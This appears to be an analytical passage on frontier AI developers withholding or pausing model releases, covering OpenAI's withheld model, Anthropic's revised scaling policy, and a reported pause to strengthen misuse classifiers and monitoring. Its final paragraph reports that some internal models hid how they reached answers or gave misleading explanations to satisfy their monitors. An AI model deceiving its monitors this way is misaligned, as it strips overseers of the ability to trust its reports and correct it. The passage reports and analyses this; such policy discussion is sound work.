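OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable model when there is no adequate mitigation. But the main problem seems to have been the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A capability test alone might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber capabilities.

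Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a serious argument for that condition. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer prevents little harm by withholding its own, and in the example the test loses its value once more than half of the loss would occur anyway. Google's framework similarly lets the company consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. But if every developer reasons this way, all of them may release models that each would have withheld if the others had done the same. The new policy also makes a positive result less informative to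 outsiders, who can't tell in advance whether Anthropic will think its lead is large enough.

Anthropic has since done more than that policy requires. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly" and reports that the evaluation organizations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with access to its models similar to that of employees.

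News reports disagree about the length of the pause. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (a CNN story on Scripps News) and KTVU both say that the six weeks apply to training the next model, and Scripps News treats the release pause as a separate decision. That reading fits Amodei's words better, since he tied the release to better classifiers rather than to a date. According to Scripps News, he described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a specific risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones, which gives evaluators some time to test it first.

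Anthropic's employees may have influenced these decisions. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that control over AI was falling dangerously far behind its power. IBTimes UK's summary adds that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the detection rate may be falling as the loss from a missed capability grows. A developer with no reliable mitigation would then have more reason to withhold a model even after a negative result.
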